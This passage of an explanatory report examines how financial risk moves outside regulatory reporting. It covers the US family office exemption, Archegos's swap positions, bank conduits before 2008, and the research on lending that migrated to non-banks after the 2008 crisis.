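# How risk moves outside regulatory reporting: shadow banking, family offices, Archegos and AI reporting thresholds

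## Who has to report to financial regulators, and why were family offices exempt?

Financial regulators learn most of what they know about markets from reports that certain firms must file by law. A US bank sends its supervisors a balance sheet every quarter. Managers of large hedge funds, which invest for wealthy and institutional clients, report how much the funds have borrowed to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator. Other firms take positions of similar size and kind but file little or nothing. The reporting perimeter is the line between firms that must report and those that need not. It determines what regulators can see and gives firms a reason to change their legal form, contracts or size.

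Risk outside regulatory reporting drew wide attention in March 2021, when Archegos Capital Management, an American family office that invested one man's fortune, defaulted on payments it owed to several large banks. The banks lost more than $10 billion, according to *Leverage and derivatives* (2022), a study by ESMA, the European Union's securities regulator. A family office manages the wealth of one family and takes no outside investors, and US law had exempted such firms from almost all reporting to financial regulators. Lawmakers have since set similar thresholds for developers of artificial intelligence, whose duties begin at a certain amount of computing power or revenue.

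### By entity, by activity, by size

Lawmakers can attach a reporting duty to a type of firm, such as a bank, an insurer or a registered investment adviser. Regulators then get a view of the whole firm, but only of firms that fit a legal definition. Rules of this sort miss any entity that the definitions leave out, a weakness that the Financial Stability Board's *Leverage in Nonbank Financial Intermediation* (2025) acknowledges. (The Board coordinates the work of national financial regulators.)

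Another approach attaches the reporting duty to an activity or instrument, whoever uses it. Under EMIR, the European Union's derivatives regulation, every EU party to a derivative contract except private individuals must report the trade to a central database. The Financial Stability Board notes that data on single trades tend to reach regulators faster and in finer detail than reports on whole firms. But each record covers only one trade, so someone has to add up a firm's trades to see its overall position.

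The remaining criterion is size. A threshold is the size, such as a certain value of assets managed, at which a duty begins. It spares small firms the cost of filing, on the theory that their activities are too small to matter.

Most reporting duties depend on the kind of entity, the kind of instrument and the size of the holdings. American investment managers, for instance, must publish their holdings of certain securities, mostly listed shares, once those holdings reach $100 million. A position goes unreported if it fails to meet any one of these criteria.

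### Leverage and the contracts that supply it

Leverage is exposure larger than the investor's own money. The Financial Stability Board calls it financial leverage when the investor borrows, and synthetic leverage when the investor uses derivatives, which are contracts whose value depends on the price of something else.

Much of the world's leverage passes through shadow banking, which is bank-like lending and borrowing outside regulated banks. Officials now prefer the term "non-bank financial intermediation", but the press still uses the older one, as in Bloomberg's *Shadow Banks Cross $250 Trillion Mark As Watchdog Warns on Data* (2025). The Financial Stability Board (2025) put the assets of all non-bank financial firms at $256.8 trillion at the end of 2024, or 51% of the world's financial assets, but that total includes pension funds and insurers. Its narrower measure, limited to entities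 whose credit business may carry bank-like risks, came to $76.3 trillion.

Hedge funds and family offices get their leverage mainly from prime brokers, the parts of banks that finance and service their trades. A prime broker protects itself by demanding margin, which is collateral against possible losses. The client posts initial margin when a trade begins and variation margin as the price moves against it.

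In a total return swap, a bank pays its client any gains on a share, and the client pays the bank any losses plus a fee. The client does not own the share. In ESMA's example, a client with €100 million whose bank asks for initial margin of 20% can take on swaps covering €500 million of shares, five times its capital. If the shares then rise or fall by 10%, the client gains or loses €50 million, half its capital.

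The same client could get the same exposure the older way, by borrowing €400 million from the prime broker, buying €500 million of shares and leaving them with the bank as collateral. Apart from fees and financing terms, the gains and losses would be the same. But the client owns the shares if it uses a loan, whereas with a swap the bank normally buys them, so that a rise in their price covers what it owes the client, and the client holds only a contract. Any reporting duty based on share ownership will therefore treat the same bet differently depending on whether the client uses a loan or a swap.

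### What each firm had to file in March 2021

In the United States, banks report their balance sheets to supervisors in the Call Report. Investment advisers register publicly on Form ADV, which covers their owners, fees, services and disciplinary history. Larger registered advisers also file Form PF, a confidential report on their private funds' size, borrowing and exposure to trading partners. Managers publicly disclose the listed shares they hold on Form 13F. Investors disclose a stake above 5% in a single company on Schedule 13D, or on the shorter 13G if they do not seek control.

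| Filing | Trigger | Time lag | Did total return swaps count? | US bank | Registered hedge fund adviser | Family office |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call Report | Being an insured bank | About 30 days after each quarter | Yes, in totals across all clients | Yes | No | No |
| Form ADV | Registration as an investment adviser | 90 days after the financial year | No; it contains no list of positions | No | Yes | No |
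| Form PF | Registration, plus $150 million in private funds | 60 days after each quarter for hedge fund advisers with $1.5 billion or more; 120 days after the year for smaller ones | Yes, by class of asset | No | Yes | No |
| Form 13F | Discretion over $100 million of listed US shares | 45 days after each quarter | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Schedule 13D or 13G | More than 5% of a listed company's voting shares | 10 days for 13D; up to 45 days after the year for 13G | Generally no | Yes | Yes | Yes |

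Family offices still had some reporting duties. In June 2026 the law firm Squire Patton Boggs was still warning them that Form 13F applies to them, and described it as a trap for offices that assume their exemption covers everything. But both of the filings that family offices owed covered only shares they owned, not swaps. An office that borrowed money and bought $1 billion of one company's shares had to disclose this publicly, but an office that took the same exposure through swaps did not. The banks that bought the shares to hedge those swaps reported them in their own filings, which did not show which client had made the bet.

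Unlike the United States, some European countries counted total return swaps under their rules on large stakes. According to a survey cited by ESMA, the swaps counted in Germany, France, Italy, Spain and several other countries, but not in Norway or Croatia. The United States also had no activity-based reporting for these contracts until November 2021, when its rules for reporting swaps on single shares took effect.

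### From fifteen clients to ten generations

Most family offices were exempt from registration for decades before the current family office rule existed. The Investment Advisers Act of 1940 regulates anyone who makes a business of advising others on securities for compensation, which includes a family office that charges the family for its services. Most offices avoided registering under the Act through a provision written for small advisers. It exempted advisers that had fewer than 15 clients in the previous 12 months, did not present themselves to the public as investment advisers and did not advise a registered investment company or a business development company (a type of investment firm that US law regulates separately). A hedge fund normally counted as a single client however many investors it had, so the provision also exempted most hedge fund managers.

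Families with more members than that could ask the SEC for an individual order declaring that the Act was not meant for them. The SEC granted these orders liberally, according to Murphy's law review study of the exemption, *The Failure of Archegos Capital Management and the Modern Family Office Industry* (2022). Many offices did not apply. The SEC noticed only some of these cases, or at least seldom acted on them. In *Family Offices* (2011), the release that adopted the present rule, the SEC said it was "troubled" by letters in which lawyers seemed to concede that their clients had been operating as unregistered advisers without an exemption.

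During the 2008 financial crisis, banks short of cash called in their loans to leveraged funds, which sold shares to repay them and pushed prices down further. Congress responded in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 by repealing the 15-client exemption that hedge fund advisers had relied on, with effect from July 21, 2011. Advisers to private funds with $150 million or more then had to register, except venture capital advisers. Congress also gave the SEC power to collect data from them on leverage, trading positions and exposure to counterparties to assess systemic risk, or the danger that trouble at one firm spreads through the financial system. The SEC collects this data on Form PF and shares it with the Financial Stability Oversight Council, a committee of US regulators that the same act created.

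Repeal alone would have brought family offices under the same rules as hedge funds, but Section 409 of the Dodd-Frank Act excluded them from the Advisers Act. The section required the SEC to define "family office" consistently with its earlier orders. The Senate committee, quoted by Murphy, reasoned that the Advisers Act "is not designed to regulate the interactions of family members" and that registration would intrude on a family's privacy.

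The form of the exclusion was generous. Congress could have spared family offices the duty to register and left the rest of the Act in place. It removed them instead from the definition of an investment adviser, and every other provision fell away too, including the Act's ban on fraud by advisers and the SEC's power to examine their books. (Fraud provisions in other securities laws still apply.)

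The SEC proposed its definition in October 2010, received about 90 comments, most of them from law firms acting for family offices, and adopted the Family Office Rule in June 2011. An office qualifies if it meets three conditions:

- It advises only "family clients".
- Family clients own all of it, and family members or family entities control it.
- It does not hold itself out to the public as an investment adviser.

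Nearly all the rule's detail concerns who counts as family. The SEC first proposed defining the family by its relationship to the office's founder, but commenters objected that many offices are set up generations after someone made the money. Under the final rule, the family picks a common ancestor, living or dead, and everyone descended from that person within ten generations qualifies, along with spouses, former spouses, stepchildren and adopted children. The family can later choose a different ancestor, without paperwork, as new generations arrive. Certain senior employees can also invest, as can charities funded only by family clients. The SEC reasoned that without the ten-generation limit, a commercial advisory business could name a remote ancestor and call all its clients a family. For the same reason, it refused to extend the exclusion to offices serving several families, which must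 still register.

The rule draws a fairly careful line between a family and the public, but it sets no conditions on how much an office manages, how much it borrows or what contracts it signs. An office with $50 million in bonds qualifies on the same terms as one with $10 billion and swaps worth five times that.

The Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates US derivatives markets, also exempted family offices from its registration requirements, based on the SEC's exclusion, and many US states did the same. Under a recital to the European Union's directive on alternative investment funds, the directive and its reporting requirements do not apply to family vehicles that raise no outside capital.

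### Hedge funds that became family offices

A hedge fund manager who was rich enough could now become exempt by returning clients' money. Roughly three dozen hedge funds did so between 2011 and March 2017, according to a Wall Street Journal count that Murphy cites. Archegos had been a hedge fund called Tiger Asia before it made the same change.

George Soros converted his firm to a family office in 2011, the year of the rule. John Arnold, an energy trader, closed his fund in 2012. Steve Cohen's SAC Capital became a family office in 2014. Michael Platt's BlueCrest announced in December 2015 that it would return outside money, and Leon Cooperman announced in 2018 that his firm would do the same. David Tepper was preparing to convert his firm in May 2019. John Paulson, who had made billions by betting against the US housing market, converted his in July 2020.

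Murphy thinks the rule undoubtedly spurred this trend. Soros named regulation when he left, but the newspaper report behind that statement lists it as one reason, while Murphy calls it a primary one. The other cases are more mixed. Cohen's firm had settled a criminal insider-trading case on terms that barred it from managing clients' money for two years, and a family office let him keep investing a fortune of close to $10 billion in the meantime. Cooperman had also settled insider-trading allegations. Platt wanted to be rid of cautious institutional investors, and Arnold's office saw better returns in private markets.

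There is also no count of how many funds converted before 2011 to compare with the three dozen. A manager who returns outside capital gives up the fees on it, which for a large fund would far exceed the cost of filling in Form PF. It seems that the exemption made converting more attractive to managers who already had other reasons to do it, and that it was rarely the only reason.

Congress and the SEC had in mind offices that looked after inherited wealth and invested it conservatively. The firms that converted to family offices were run by professional traders who had analysts and prime brokers and favored concentrated bets, but they still met every condition of the rule.

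### Two purposes, one exemption

The argument for excluding family offices is that the Advisers Act exists to protect people who entrust their savings to a professional and cannot easily check what the professional does with them. A family that owns and controls its own office can dismiss the staff, read the accounts and take disputes to state court. The SEC cited access to state courts as a reason for its policy. Vicki Odette, a lawyer who represents investment managers, told The Dallas Morning News in August 2026 that regulation exists for passive outside investors, while families regard the money as their own (Haynes Boone, *Hall and Odette in The Dallas Morning News*, 2026). She saw no compelling reason to take away their privacy.

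The exemption is hard to fault as far as the families themselves are concerned, since no one has identified a family that needed the SEC to protect it from its own office. But a family office with five times leverage can also expose its lenders to losses, along with the lenders' depositors, shareholders and other clients, and the family's consent to the risk does not protect them.

Form PF applies only to advisers registered under the Advisers Act. When Congress exempted family offices from the Act because families need no protection, it also exempted them from the data collection it was setting up in the same title of the same statute to monitor leverage. Murphy found nothing in the legislative history to suggest that anyone explicitly considered this, and guesses, reasonably, that lawmakers thought family offices were too conservative to threaten the system. Fifteen years later, Odette's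 colleague Evan Hall, speaking to the same newspaper, asked, "Where are we collecting the market data on what these guys are doing?" He could think of no filing aimed directly at the systemic risk from family offices.

Defenders of the exemption reply that family offices pose little systemic risk. Hester Peirce of the SEC and Brian Quintenz of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, both commissioners when Archegos fell, disputed the view that its losses showed a threat to the financial system. ESMA also concluded that the collapse had not damaged financial stability, because markets were calm and the banks had enough capital. But those conditions don't depend on family offices, and they may not hold next time.

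Privacy is a weaker objection to a systemic-risk report than to registration. Form ADV, the registration form, is public, but Form PF, the systemic-risk report, is confidential, so a family could report its borrowing to the SEC without its rivals or the press finding out. The objection about cost is stronger, since thousands of offices that borrow little would have to fill in a form so that regulators could find the few that borrow a lot. A size threshold would remove most of that burden, but it would also create a new limit for offices to stay under. The chief executive of Morgan Stanley, one of Archegos's prime brokers, said after the collapse that family offices were less transparent than hedge funds and that better information would help to find problems.

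### How many family offices are there?

Nobody knows precisely how many family offices there are, partly because exempt offices don't file the form that regulators use to count registered advisers. The only figures are commercial estimates.

Deloitte's *Defining the Family Office Landscape, 2024* (2024) provides the most widely quoted recent figures. It counted 8,030 single family offices worldwide, up from 6,130 in 2019, with $3.1 trillion under management. It placed 3,180 of them in North America and projected 10,720 offices with $5.4 trillion by 2030. The data vendor With Intelligence listed offices one at a time and got a different result. Its *Single Family Office Asset Pools 2025* (2025) covers 3,019 single family offices and attributes at least $4.67 trillion to them.

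The vendor counts fewer than half as many family offices as Deloitte but 50% more assets, an average of about $1.5 billion per office against less than $400 million. The vendor may have found the largest offices first, which would explain some of the difference in averages, but a partial list should not have more total assets than the whole population. Both firms are estimating assets that the owners prefer to keep private, and at least one of the totals must be far off.

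The counts of family offices are no more reliable. With Intelligence's *Assessing global single family office numbers* compares a 2016 estimate of 10,000 by the accounting firm EY with one of 20,000 by its competitor KPMG, and calls the few global estimates little more than guesswork. With Intelligence sells a rival database, so it has an interest in saying this, but its main example is a good one. In March 2024, Deloitte estimated that Hong Kong had 2,703 single family offices, in a study for a government body that works to attract them. Deloitte's global report from the same year gives 2,290 for all of Asia Pacific. The Hong Kong study inferred its number from the population of wealthy people and included 535 offices for families worth between $10 million and $30 million, which most specialists consider too little to support an office. Without those offices, the Hong Kong estimate is still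 2,168, almost the entire regional total.

With Intelligence had 2,700 offices on file at the time and estimated that there were about 2,500 more it would find and perhaps 2,000 it never would. The total of about 7,200 is close to Deloitte's global number. The database company FINTRX listed 4,503 firms at the end of March 2026, according to InvestmentNews' *Family offices expand global footprint as entrepreneurial wealth drives new formations* (2026), but its list mixes single-family and multi-family offices. A fair working estimate is 7,000 to 8,000 single-family offices with $3 trillion to $5 trillion in assets, though the true asset figure could easily lie outside that range. Estimates from around the time of Archegos ranged from $6 trillion to $10 trillion.

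All of these estimates cover assets but not borrowing or swaps, so they don't show how much leverage family offices carry.

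## Why do lending and leverage move outside the perimeter, and how much has moved?

Congress put family offices outside the perimeter. Most of the lending that has moved outside did so because a rule made a loan more expensive for a bank to hold than for someone else, or more expensive to hold in one legal form than in another. Economists have described this pattern for more than forty years, but it is harder to measure because business that moves often drops out of the data.

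### The boundary problem

A financial rule that works will stop some firms from doing something profitable. Competitors the rule does not cover can carry on, so customers and money move to them. The British economist Charles Goodhart called this the boundary problem, and in *The Boundary Problem in Financial Regulation* (2008) he considered it a long-term weakness of almost any system of financial regulation, including several reforms under discussion at the time.

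An appendix with the same title in *The fundamental principles of financial regulation*, a set of reform proposals written during the 2008 crisis, gives the full argument. Bank capital is shareholders' money, which absorbs losses before depositors and other creditors lose anything. Shareholders expect a higher return than lenders do, so when regulators raise capital requirements during a boom, banks have to fund more of each loan with capital and earn less on the loan. Lenders without such a requirement can offer better terms and take the business. To win some of it back, banks set up affiliates that the rule does not reach.

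When the boom ends, creditors of the outside firms rush to move their money back to the banks, which governments protect, and the outside firms have to sell assets at whatever price they can get. A boundary between protected and unprotected firms therefore encourages lending outside it during booms and worsens the crises that follow.

Some rules raise profits, either because customers trust a regulated product more or because the rules keep rivals out. Firms have no reason to escape these rules, so the argument doesn't apply to them. A corollary in the appendix is that if nobody is trying to get around a rule, it may be having no effect.

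None of the obvious remedies works well. Regulating no one would leave cash safer than bank deposits, so people would still withdraw their deposits for cash in a panic. Regulating everyone alike would probably require controls on moving money abroad, since borrowers could otherwise go to foreign lenders. Regulators could ban banks from financing unregulated firms, but foreign banks might then supply the credit, or hedge funds might jointly set up an institution to supply it.

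By 1973, constraints on ordinary banks in Britain had left much of the property lending to "fringe banks" outside the main controls. When the property market collapsed that autumn, the fringe banks collapsed too. The Bank of England organized a rescue of the better ones, and the Banking Act of 1979 extended regulation to all banks.

Still, regulators may sometimes be glad when lending leaves the banks they supervise. Foreign banks financed Canary Wharf, a huge office development in London, and according to the same appendix, British regulators were relieved that their own banks had not. Bank regulation is meant to keep important banks from failing, so if risky loans go to investors who can bear the losses, the rule has worked, even if total lending is no smaller. This is true only if the risk actually leaves the banks.

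### Rules and avoidance as a cycle

The economist Edward Kane described the same pressure as a repeating cycle in which regulators impose a rule, firms find a way around it, and regulators write a new rule that firms then try to avoid. *Loose Ends in Capital Regulation* (Kane, 2011) borrows Hegel's terms for the stages. The rule is the thesis, avoidance is the antithesis, and the new rule is a synthesis that becomes the next thesis.

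Speed matters a great deal in this account. Thirty years earlier, Kane's (1981) *Accelerating Inflation, Technological Innovation, and the Decreasing Effectiveness of Banking Regulation* had used it to explain the upheaval in American banking in the 1960s and 1970s. Kane hypothesized that bank managers adapt faster than the agencies that supervise them, so regulators fall further behind when technology and markets change quickly.

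Kane distinguished avoidance, which respects the wording of a rule while defeating its purpose, from evasion, which breaks the rule. *The Inevitability of Shadowy Banking* (Kane, 2012) gives the example of CDARS, a service for large depositors. American deposit insurance covers each depositor only up to a limit at any one bank. CDARS split a large deposit into pieces below the limit and spread them among member banks, so that one depositor could insure as much as $50 million. The operator collected the fees, and the public insurer took on the extra risk. More than 3,000 institutions joined, and Kane thought this gave the scheme something like squatter's rights, because authorities dislike undoing a practice that so many firms use.

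In Goodhart's account, firms move outside the perimeter because regulation costs them money. Kane adds that they try to keep the benefits of government protection after leaving. If creditors expect a government to rescue a large borrower, they lend to it at low rates even if it doesn't pay for deposit insurance or hold much capital. On this view, business should move to places that are outside the rules but close enough to a bank to benefit from a rescue.

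Kane's cycle is hard to test as a general theory. It predicts that avoidance will follow regulation, but not how much or how soon, and it can fit almost any episode in financial history. The evidence therefore has to come from particular rules and markets.

### Relocation, growth outside and changes of contract

Lending or leverage ends up outside the perimeter in three main ways. Existing business can relocate, as when a hedge fund becomes a family office or a bank sells a loan to an investment fund. New business can start outside it, as when a home buyer who would once have borrowed from a bank goes to a mortgage company. Or a firm can keep the same exposure and change the contract, for instance by replacing shares with a total return swap, or a loan with a guarantee.

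The way risk moves outside the perimeter affects what regulators can see. When a bank sells a loan, its reports normally show that the loan has gone, and sometimes who bought it. A loan that a non-bank originated may not appear in any regulator's records. A change of contract can be the most misleading, because the firm's reported risk falls while its actual risk stays the same. The largest well-measured example of such a change is the conduits that banks built before 2008.

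### How a bank could hold $1 billion of loans with $8 million of capital

A conduit was a company that a bank or other sponsor set up to hold loans and securities. It paid for them by selling commercial paper, a form of short-term debt, mostly to money market funds. The assets typically matured in three to five years and the paper in 30 days or less, so the conduit had to keep selling new paper to repay the old.

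*Securitization without risk transfer* (Acharya, Schnabl and Suarez, 2013) draws on reports on all 938 conduits that the rating agency Moody's covered between 2001 and 2009, effectively the whole market. In the United States, the outstanding commercial paper issued by conduits doubled from $650 billion in January 2004 to $1.3 trillion in July 2007. That market was then larger than the market for Treasury bills, the US government's short-term debt.

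Money market funds wanted to be sure of getting their money back, so nearly every sponsor guaranteed the paper. With a credit guarantee, the bank promised to repay investors whatever happened to the conduit's assets, so regulators required as much capital as if the bank owned them. With a liquidity guarantee, the bank promised to repay investors unless the assets were in default. In theory this covered only a temporary shortage of buyers for new paper, so regulators required much less capital, or none.

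In practice, a liquidity guarantee protected investors about as well as a credit guarantee. Banks defined default by measures that move slowly, such as the share of loans in arrears or a downgrade below investment grade. Half of the outstanding paper had a maturity of 28 days or less. At the first bad news, investors could let their paper mature and collect their money from the bank well before the assets met the definition of default.

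The standard rule required banks to hold capital equal to 8% of their risk-weighted assets. The table applies this rule to $1 billion of ordinary loans with a risk weight of 100%.

| How the bank held the risk | Share of the $1 billion that counted | Capital needed |
|---|---|---|
| Loans on its own books | 100% | $80 million |
| Credit guarantee to a conduit | 100% | $80 million |
| Liquidity guarantee, US rules before 2004 | 0% | None |
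| Liquidity guarantee, US rules after 2004 | 10% | $8 million |
| Liquidity guarantee, standardized Basel II rules in Europe | 20% | $16 million |

Conduits with liquidity guarantees usually also had a separate credit guarantee on 5% to 10% of their assets. By the same arithmetic, that guarantee would add $4 million to $8 million, still a small fraction of $80 million.

Acharya and colleagues estimate what this discount was worth. If shareholders expect 5 percentage points a year more than short-term lenders, holding $80 million of capital against $1 billion of conduit assets costs a bank an extra $4 million a year. Conduits appear to have earned about 0.1% of their assets, or $1 million on that $1 billion, so a bank holding full capital would have lost $3 million a year. With $8 million of capital, the extra cost drops to $400,000 and the conduit is profitable. The earnings figure comes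 from only two banks that reported conduit fees separately, but actual earnings would have to be four times as high for conduits to break even under the full requirement.

### Did the capital rules cause the growth?

The rule changes fit Kane's cycle well. The energy company Enron, which failed in 2001, had hidden its debts in vehicles built much like conduits. The board that sets American accounting standards began a review, and the conduit market stopped growing. In December 2003 the board told banks to put conduits on their balance sheets. Seven months later, the bank regulators permanently excluded conduit assets from the main capital calculation and introduced the 10% charge for liquidity guarantees. There had been no charge before, but banks had feared a much larger one, and the market started growing again.

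US banks also had to meet a simpler test, which compared capital with total assets and ignored the discount for guarantees. To pass it, they needed the conduits off their balance sheets again. The accounting rules allowed this if a bank sold the conduit's expected loss to an outside investor. Past defaults had been rare, so the expected loss was only about 0.1% of assets by one industry estimate. The bank kept the risk of any larger loss. Citibank restructured conduits with $93 billion of paper in this way and kept less than $1 billion of conduit assets on its balance sheet.

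The timing alone proves little because a credit boom was also under way, but the growth was concentrated where the capital rules applied. Paper with liquidity guarantees from commercial banks rose from $500 billion in September 2004 to $900 billion in July 2007. Mortgage lenders and specialist finance firms also ran conduits, but they used these guarantees far less, and their use did not change after 2004.

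Acharya and colleagues also compared 126 large American and European banks. Banks with less equity relative to total assets had more reason to save capital, and they had more paper under liquidity guarantees. An equity ratio one standard deviation lower went with extra exposure equal to about 40% of average conduit exposure. They found no such relationship for credit guarantees, which saved no capital.

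Regulators in Spain and Portugal required as much capital for assets in a conduit as for assets on a bank's books, and banks there sponsored no conduits. Two countries are a small sample, and their banks may have found other ways to hold less capital. But their experience suggests that avoidance through conduits can disappear when moving assets into them doesn't reduce the capital required.

### Who paid when the conduits failed

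On August 9, 2007, the French bank BNP Paribas stopped withdrawals from three funds that held mortgage securities. Within a day, the interest rate on overnight conduit paper jumped from 0.1 to 1.5 percentage points above the federal funds rate, at which US banks lend to each other overnight. Investors stopped renewing their paper, and the amount outstanding fell to $833 billion by December.

Nearly all the investors got their money back. By the end of 2008, only 2.5% of the paper outstanding in July 2007 had defaulted. None of the defaulted paper had a credit or liquidity guarantee. It came from conduits with weaker guarantees, such as ones that let the issuer postpone repayment. The sponsors had to absorb the fall in the assets' value.

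No public data show the size of that fall. Acharya and colleagues assumed that conduit assets lost between 5% and 15% of their value. On that assumption, sponsors lost $68 billion to $204 billion and outside investors lost $1.7 billion to $5.2 billion. Commercial banks bore roughly three quarters of the sponsors' losses. State Street, one of the few banks to disclose a figure, lost about 23% before tax, so even the 15% assumption may be too low for some conduits. The split between sponsors and investors is much more reliable than the totals because it depends on which paper defaulted.

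Some banks had guaranteed more than they could easily afford. Citigroup's conduits were about as large as its core capital of $91 billion, and those of the Dutch bank ABN Amro were more than twice its core capital. Share prices suggest that investors paid little attention to this exposure before August 2007. From January to July, the shares of banks with large conduits did no worse than those of other banks. But over three days around August 9, the shares of a bank whose conduits equaled its equity fell about 1.1 percentage points more than those of a bank with none.

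The conduits do not support the Canary Wharf defense, because banks had removed the loans from their capital calculations but kept the risk. *The fundamental principles of financial regulation* says that many supervisors seemed surprised by how much banks relied on such vehicles, and that they should not have been.

### Mortgages after 2008

Regulators tightened the rules for banks after the crisis, and between 2007 and 2015 the share of new American home loans made by non-banks nearly doubled. In those years, online lenders also improved their technology, interest rates fell, and many banks were weak for reasons unrelated to new rules.

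To isolate the effect of regulation, Buchak, Matvos and colleagues (2018), in *Fintech, regulatory arbitrage, and the rise of shadow banks*, used four changes that affected some places more than others. Capital requirements rose. The treatment of mortgage servicing rights, which entitle a firm to collect borrowers' payments for a fee, became stricter. Banks faced lawsuits over earlier mortgages. The Office of Thrift Supervision, a federal supervisor, closed, and its banks came under another agency. Banks retreated most in the places where these burdens increased most, as we would expect if regulation drives lending out of banks, and non-banks filled part of the gap.

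This comparison shows that regulation pushed lending out of banks, but not how much of the national increase it explains. The study estimates that with a mathematical model of the mortgage market, in which regulation accounts for about 60% of non-bank growth and technology for about 30%. According to Chicago Booth's *What’s Driving the Growth in ‘Shadow Banking’*, a May 2017 draft gave up to 55% and 35%. The difference is small, but the shares do depend on choices in the model.

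Lower prices do not seem to explain the online lenders' success. In an earlier version of their paper, Buchak, Matvos and colleagues (2017) found that these lenders charged 0.14 to 0.16 percentage points more than others, apparently because borrowers would pay for better service.

Specialization also limits how far the mortgage results apply elsewhere. In a later study, Buchak, Matvos and colleagues found that non-banks replace banks in mortgages that are easy to sell on, but not in mortgages that lenders have to keep. In their model, disruptions to the market where lenders sell loans affect lending much more than changes in capital requirements do. The online lenders operated outside bank regulation but needed government support, because they relied almost entirely on Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two government-sponsored companies that support the market for standard mortgages.

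Regulation can also help non-banks without making banks lend less. A rule adopted after the crisis requires banks to hold assets they can sell quickly, and it favors securities backed by certain government-insured mortgages. Gete and Reher (2020) argue that this raised the price of those securities, which cut funding costs for the non-banks that made many of the underlying loans. They attribute 22% of the growth in non-banks' mortgage market share between 2013 and 2015 to this effect. Non-banks loosened their lending standards as a result, which increased risk but also raised homeownership.

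Sarto and Wang (2023) put more weight on interest rates. Banks borrow cheaply from depositors, which saves them a lot when market rates are high and very little when rates are near zero. As rates fell over two decades, banks' profits shrank, they closed branches, and non-banks took a larger share of lending.

These estimates cannot be added because they cover different periods and overlapping causes. The 60% and 30% in the best-known study leave only 10% of the growth for everything else, including falling interest rates. If Sarto and Wang are right that rates mattered a lot, one of those two shares is probably too high. Regulation was a major cause of the shift in mortgages, but the 60% figure is less certain than its frequent citation suggests.

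### Corporate loans after 2008

Large corporate loans are often syndicated, meaning several lenders each fund a part. US supervisors keep a confidential register of who holds these parts each year, including hedge funds and other non-banks. *The Rise of Shadow Banking* (Irani, Iyer and colleagues, 2021) uses this register to track ownership from 1993 to 2014. Over that period, the non-bank share of term loans, which a company borrows as a fixed sum, rose from about 20% to 70%. By 2002 the largest non-bank holders were collateralized loan obligations, vehicles that issue securities to buy corporate loans.

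Rules written after the crisis can't explain all of this, because non-bank holdings grew especially fast between 2002 and 2006. But banks already faced capital requirements then, and the study examines whether those requirements made them sell.

Weak banks may own worse loans, so Irani and colleagues compared banks that held shares of the same loan in the same year. Differences in loan quality therefore could not explain why some banks sold and others didn't. Banks whose capital had weakened were more likely to sell, particularly if examiners had classified the loan as troubled, which raised the capital banks had to hold against it. When the average capital of a loan's banks was one standard deviation lower, the share held by non-banks was 3.25 percentage points higher, an increase of about a seventh over the average share.

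A bank with falling capital might also have other problems that make it sell loans. The study therefore looked at Basel III, the international capital standard agreed after the crisis. Some details of the American version unexpectedly left certain banks short of capital for reasons unrelated to their corporate lending. Those banks also sold more loans, and non-banks bought them.

The result is convincing evidence that capital rules cause lending to move, but the effect is modest compared with a rise of 50 percentage points. The study does not estimate how much of that rise each cause explains. It mentions technology, better information and cheaper funding as other possible reasons for non-banks to enter the market, but does not measure their effects.

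Banks and non-banks also specialize in different kinds of loans. Non-banks bought about 70% of the shares of term loans that American banks sold, while other banks bought 92% of the shares of credit lines, which let a company draw cash whenever it needs to. Banks have deposits and access to the central bank, so they can meet sudden demands for cash more easily than a fund can.

Unlike the conduits, these sales transferred risk away from banks, but they made credit less dependable. In 2008, companies whose loans had more non-bank funding had their credit cut more, and the market prices of those loans fell further. The effects were strongest where the holders were hedge funds and broker-dealers, whose own funding could disappear quickly. This is the reversal that Goodhart's argument predicts. Irani and colleagues do not conclude whether the change was harmful overall, because non-banks may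 also have made loans cheaper or easier to get in normal times.

### How much is outside now?

The totals for the whole sector are a poor measure of how much lending and leverage has moved. The Financial Stability Board's $256.8 trillion total includes much business that was never in banks, and it rises whenever share prices do. The narrower $76.3 trillion total measures what non-banks hold, but not how much of it banks would otherwise have held. Older totals are rougher. Acharya and colleagues cite an estimate that shadow banking grew from almost nothing in 1980 to between $15 trillion and $20 trillion by 2008.

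The figures for conduit paper and syndicated loans are more reliable because a dealer, a clearing agent or a bank recorded the transactions. The loan register covered loans of more than $20 million that at least three supervised institutions shared, or that at least two had bought part of. It included hedge funds' holdings only because banks had been involved in the same loans.

In private credit, investment funds lend directly to companies, often without such a group of banks. A loan from a single fund would not have qualified for the register. Commercial data firms put the market at roughly $1.5 trillion to $2 trillion in 2025, but these are outside estimates that vary with what each firm counts as private credit.

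Banks also finance the lenders that compete with them. In one case that Irani and colleagues cite, supervisors told banks to tighten their standards for risky corporate loans, and non-banks took over some of the business, possibly with money borrowed from banks. By 2025 American banks' loans to non-bank financial firms exceeded $1 trillion, according to Federal Reserve data. This figure is more reliable than most because it comes from banks' own reports, but it leaves out what the same borrowers owe to others.

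Two American bankruptcies in September 2025 showed why those other debts matter. Tricolor sold cars to people with poor credit and financed the purchases. In December 2025, federal prosecutors charged its founder with fraud, including pledging the same car loans to more than one lender. First Brands, a car parts maker, had ordinary debt but had also raised billions of dollars against its customers' unpaid invoices. After it failed, its advisers investigated whether it had sold some of those invoices more than once.

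Pledging the same collateral twice without telling the lenders is evasion in Kane's sense, so these cases differ from the legal movement of business that Goodhart described. Two failures are also too few to show how common the practice is. But some of the lenders were closely supervised banks, and JPMorgan Chase alone wrote off $170 million on Tricolor. A bank can report its own loan accurately without knowing that another lender has a claim on the same collateral.

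## How did Archegos build its positions without anyone seeing the whole?

Archegos's banks had much the same problem as Tricolor's lenders. Each bank knew its own contracts with Archegos but not the ones that other banks had signed on the same shares.

Most of the detail comes from two documents. Credit Suisse's board commissioned the *Report on Archegos Capital Management* (2021) after the bank lost about $5.5 billion, and the law firm Paul, Weiss conducted more than 80 interviews for it. The SEC's *Complaint* (2022), which opened a civil case against Archegos and four of its staff, describes internal messages and calls with eight unnamed banks. Its claims are allegations, but a jury later convicted Archegos's founder of fraud and market manipulation.

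### From Tiger Asia to Archegos

Bill Hwang ran Tiger Asia, a New York hedge fund firm that traded mainly Asian shares. In 2012 he pleaded guilty on the firm's behalf to criminal charges over insider trading, and he and the firm settled a civil case with the SEC. Hwang returned his clients' money and turned the firm into a family office, Archegos, with about $500 million.

The SEC had also barred Hwang from acting as an investment adviser, according to a prosecution filing reported by Inner City Press. Because of the family office exemption, the bar did not stop him from running Archegos.

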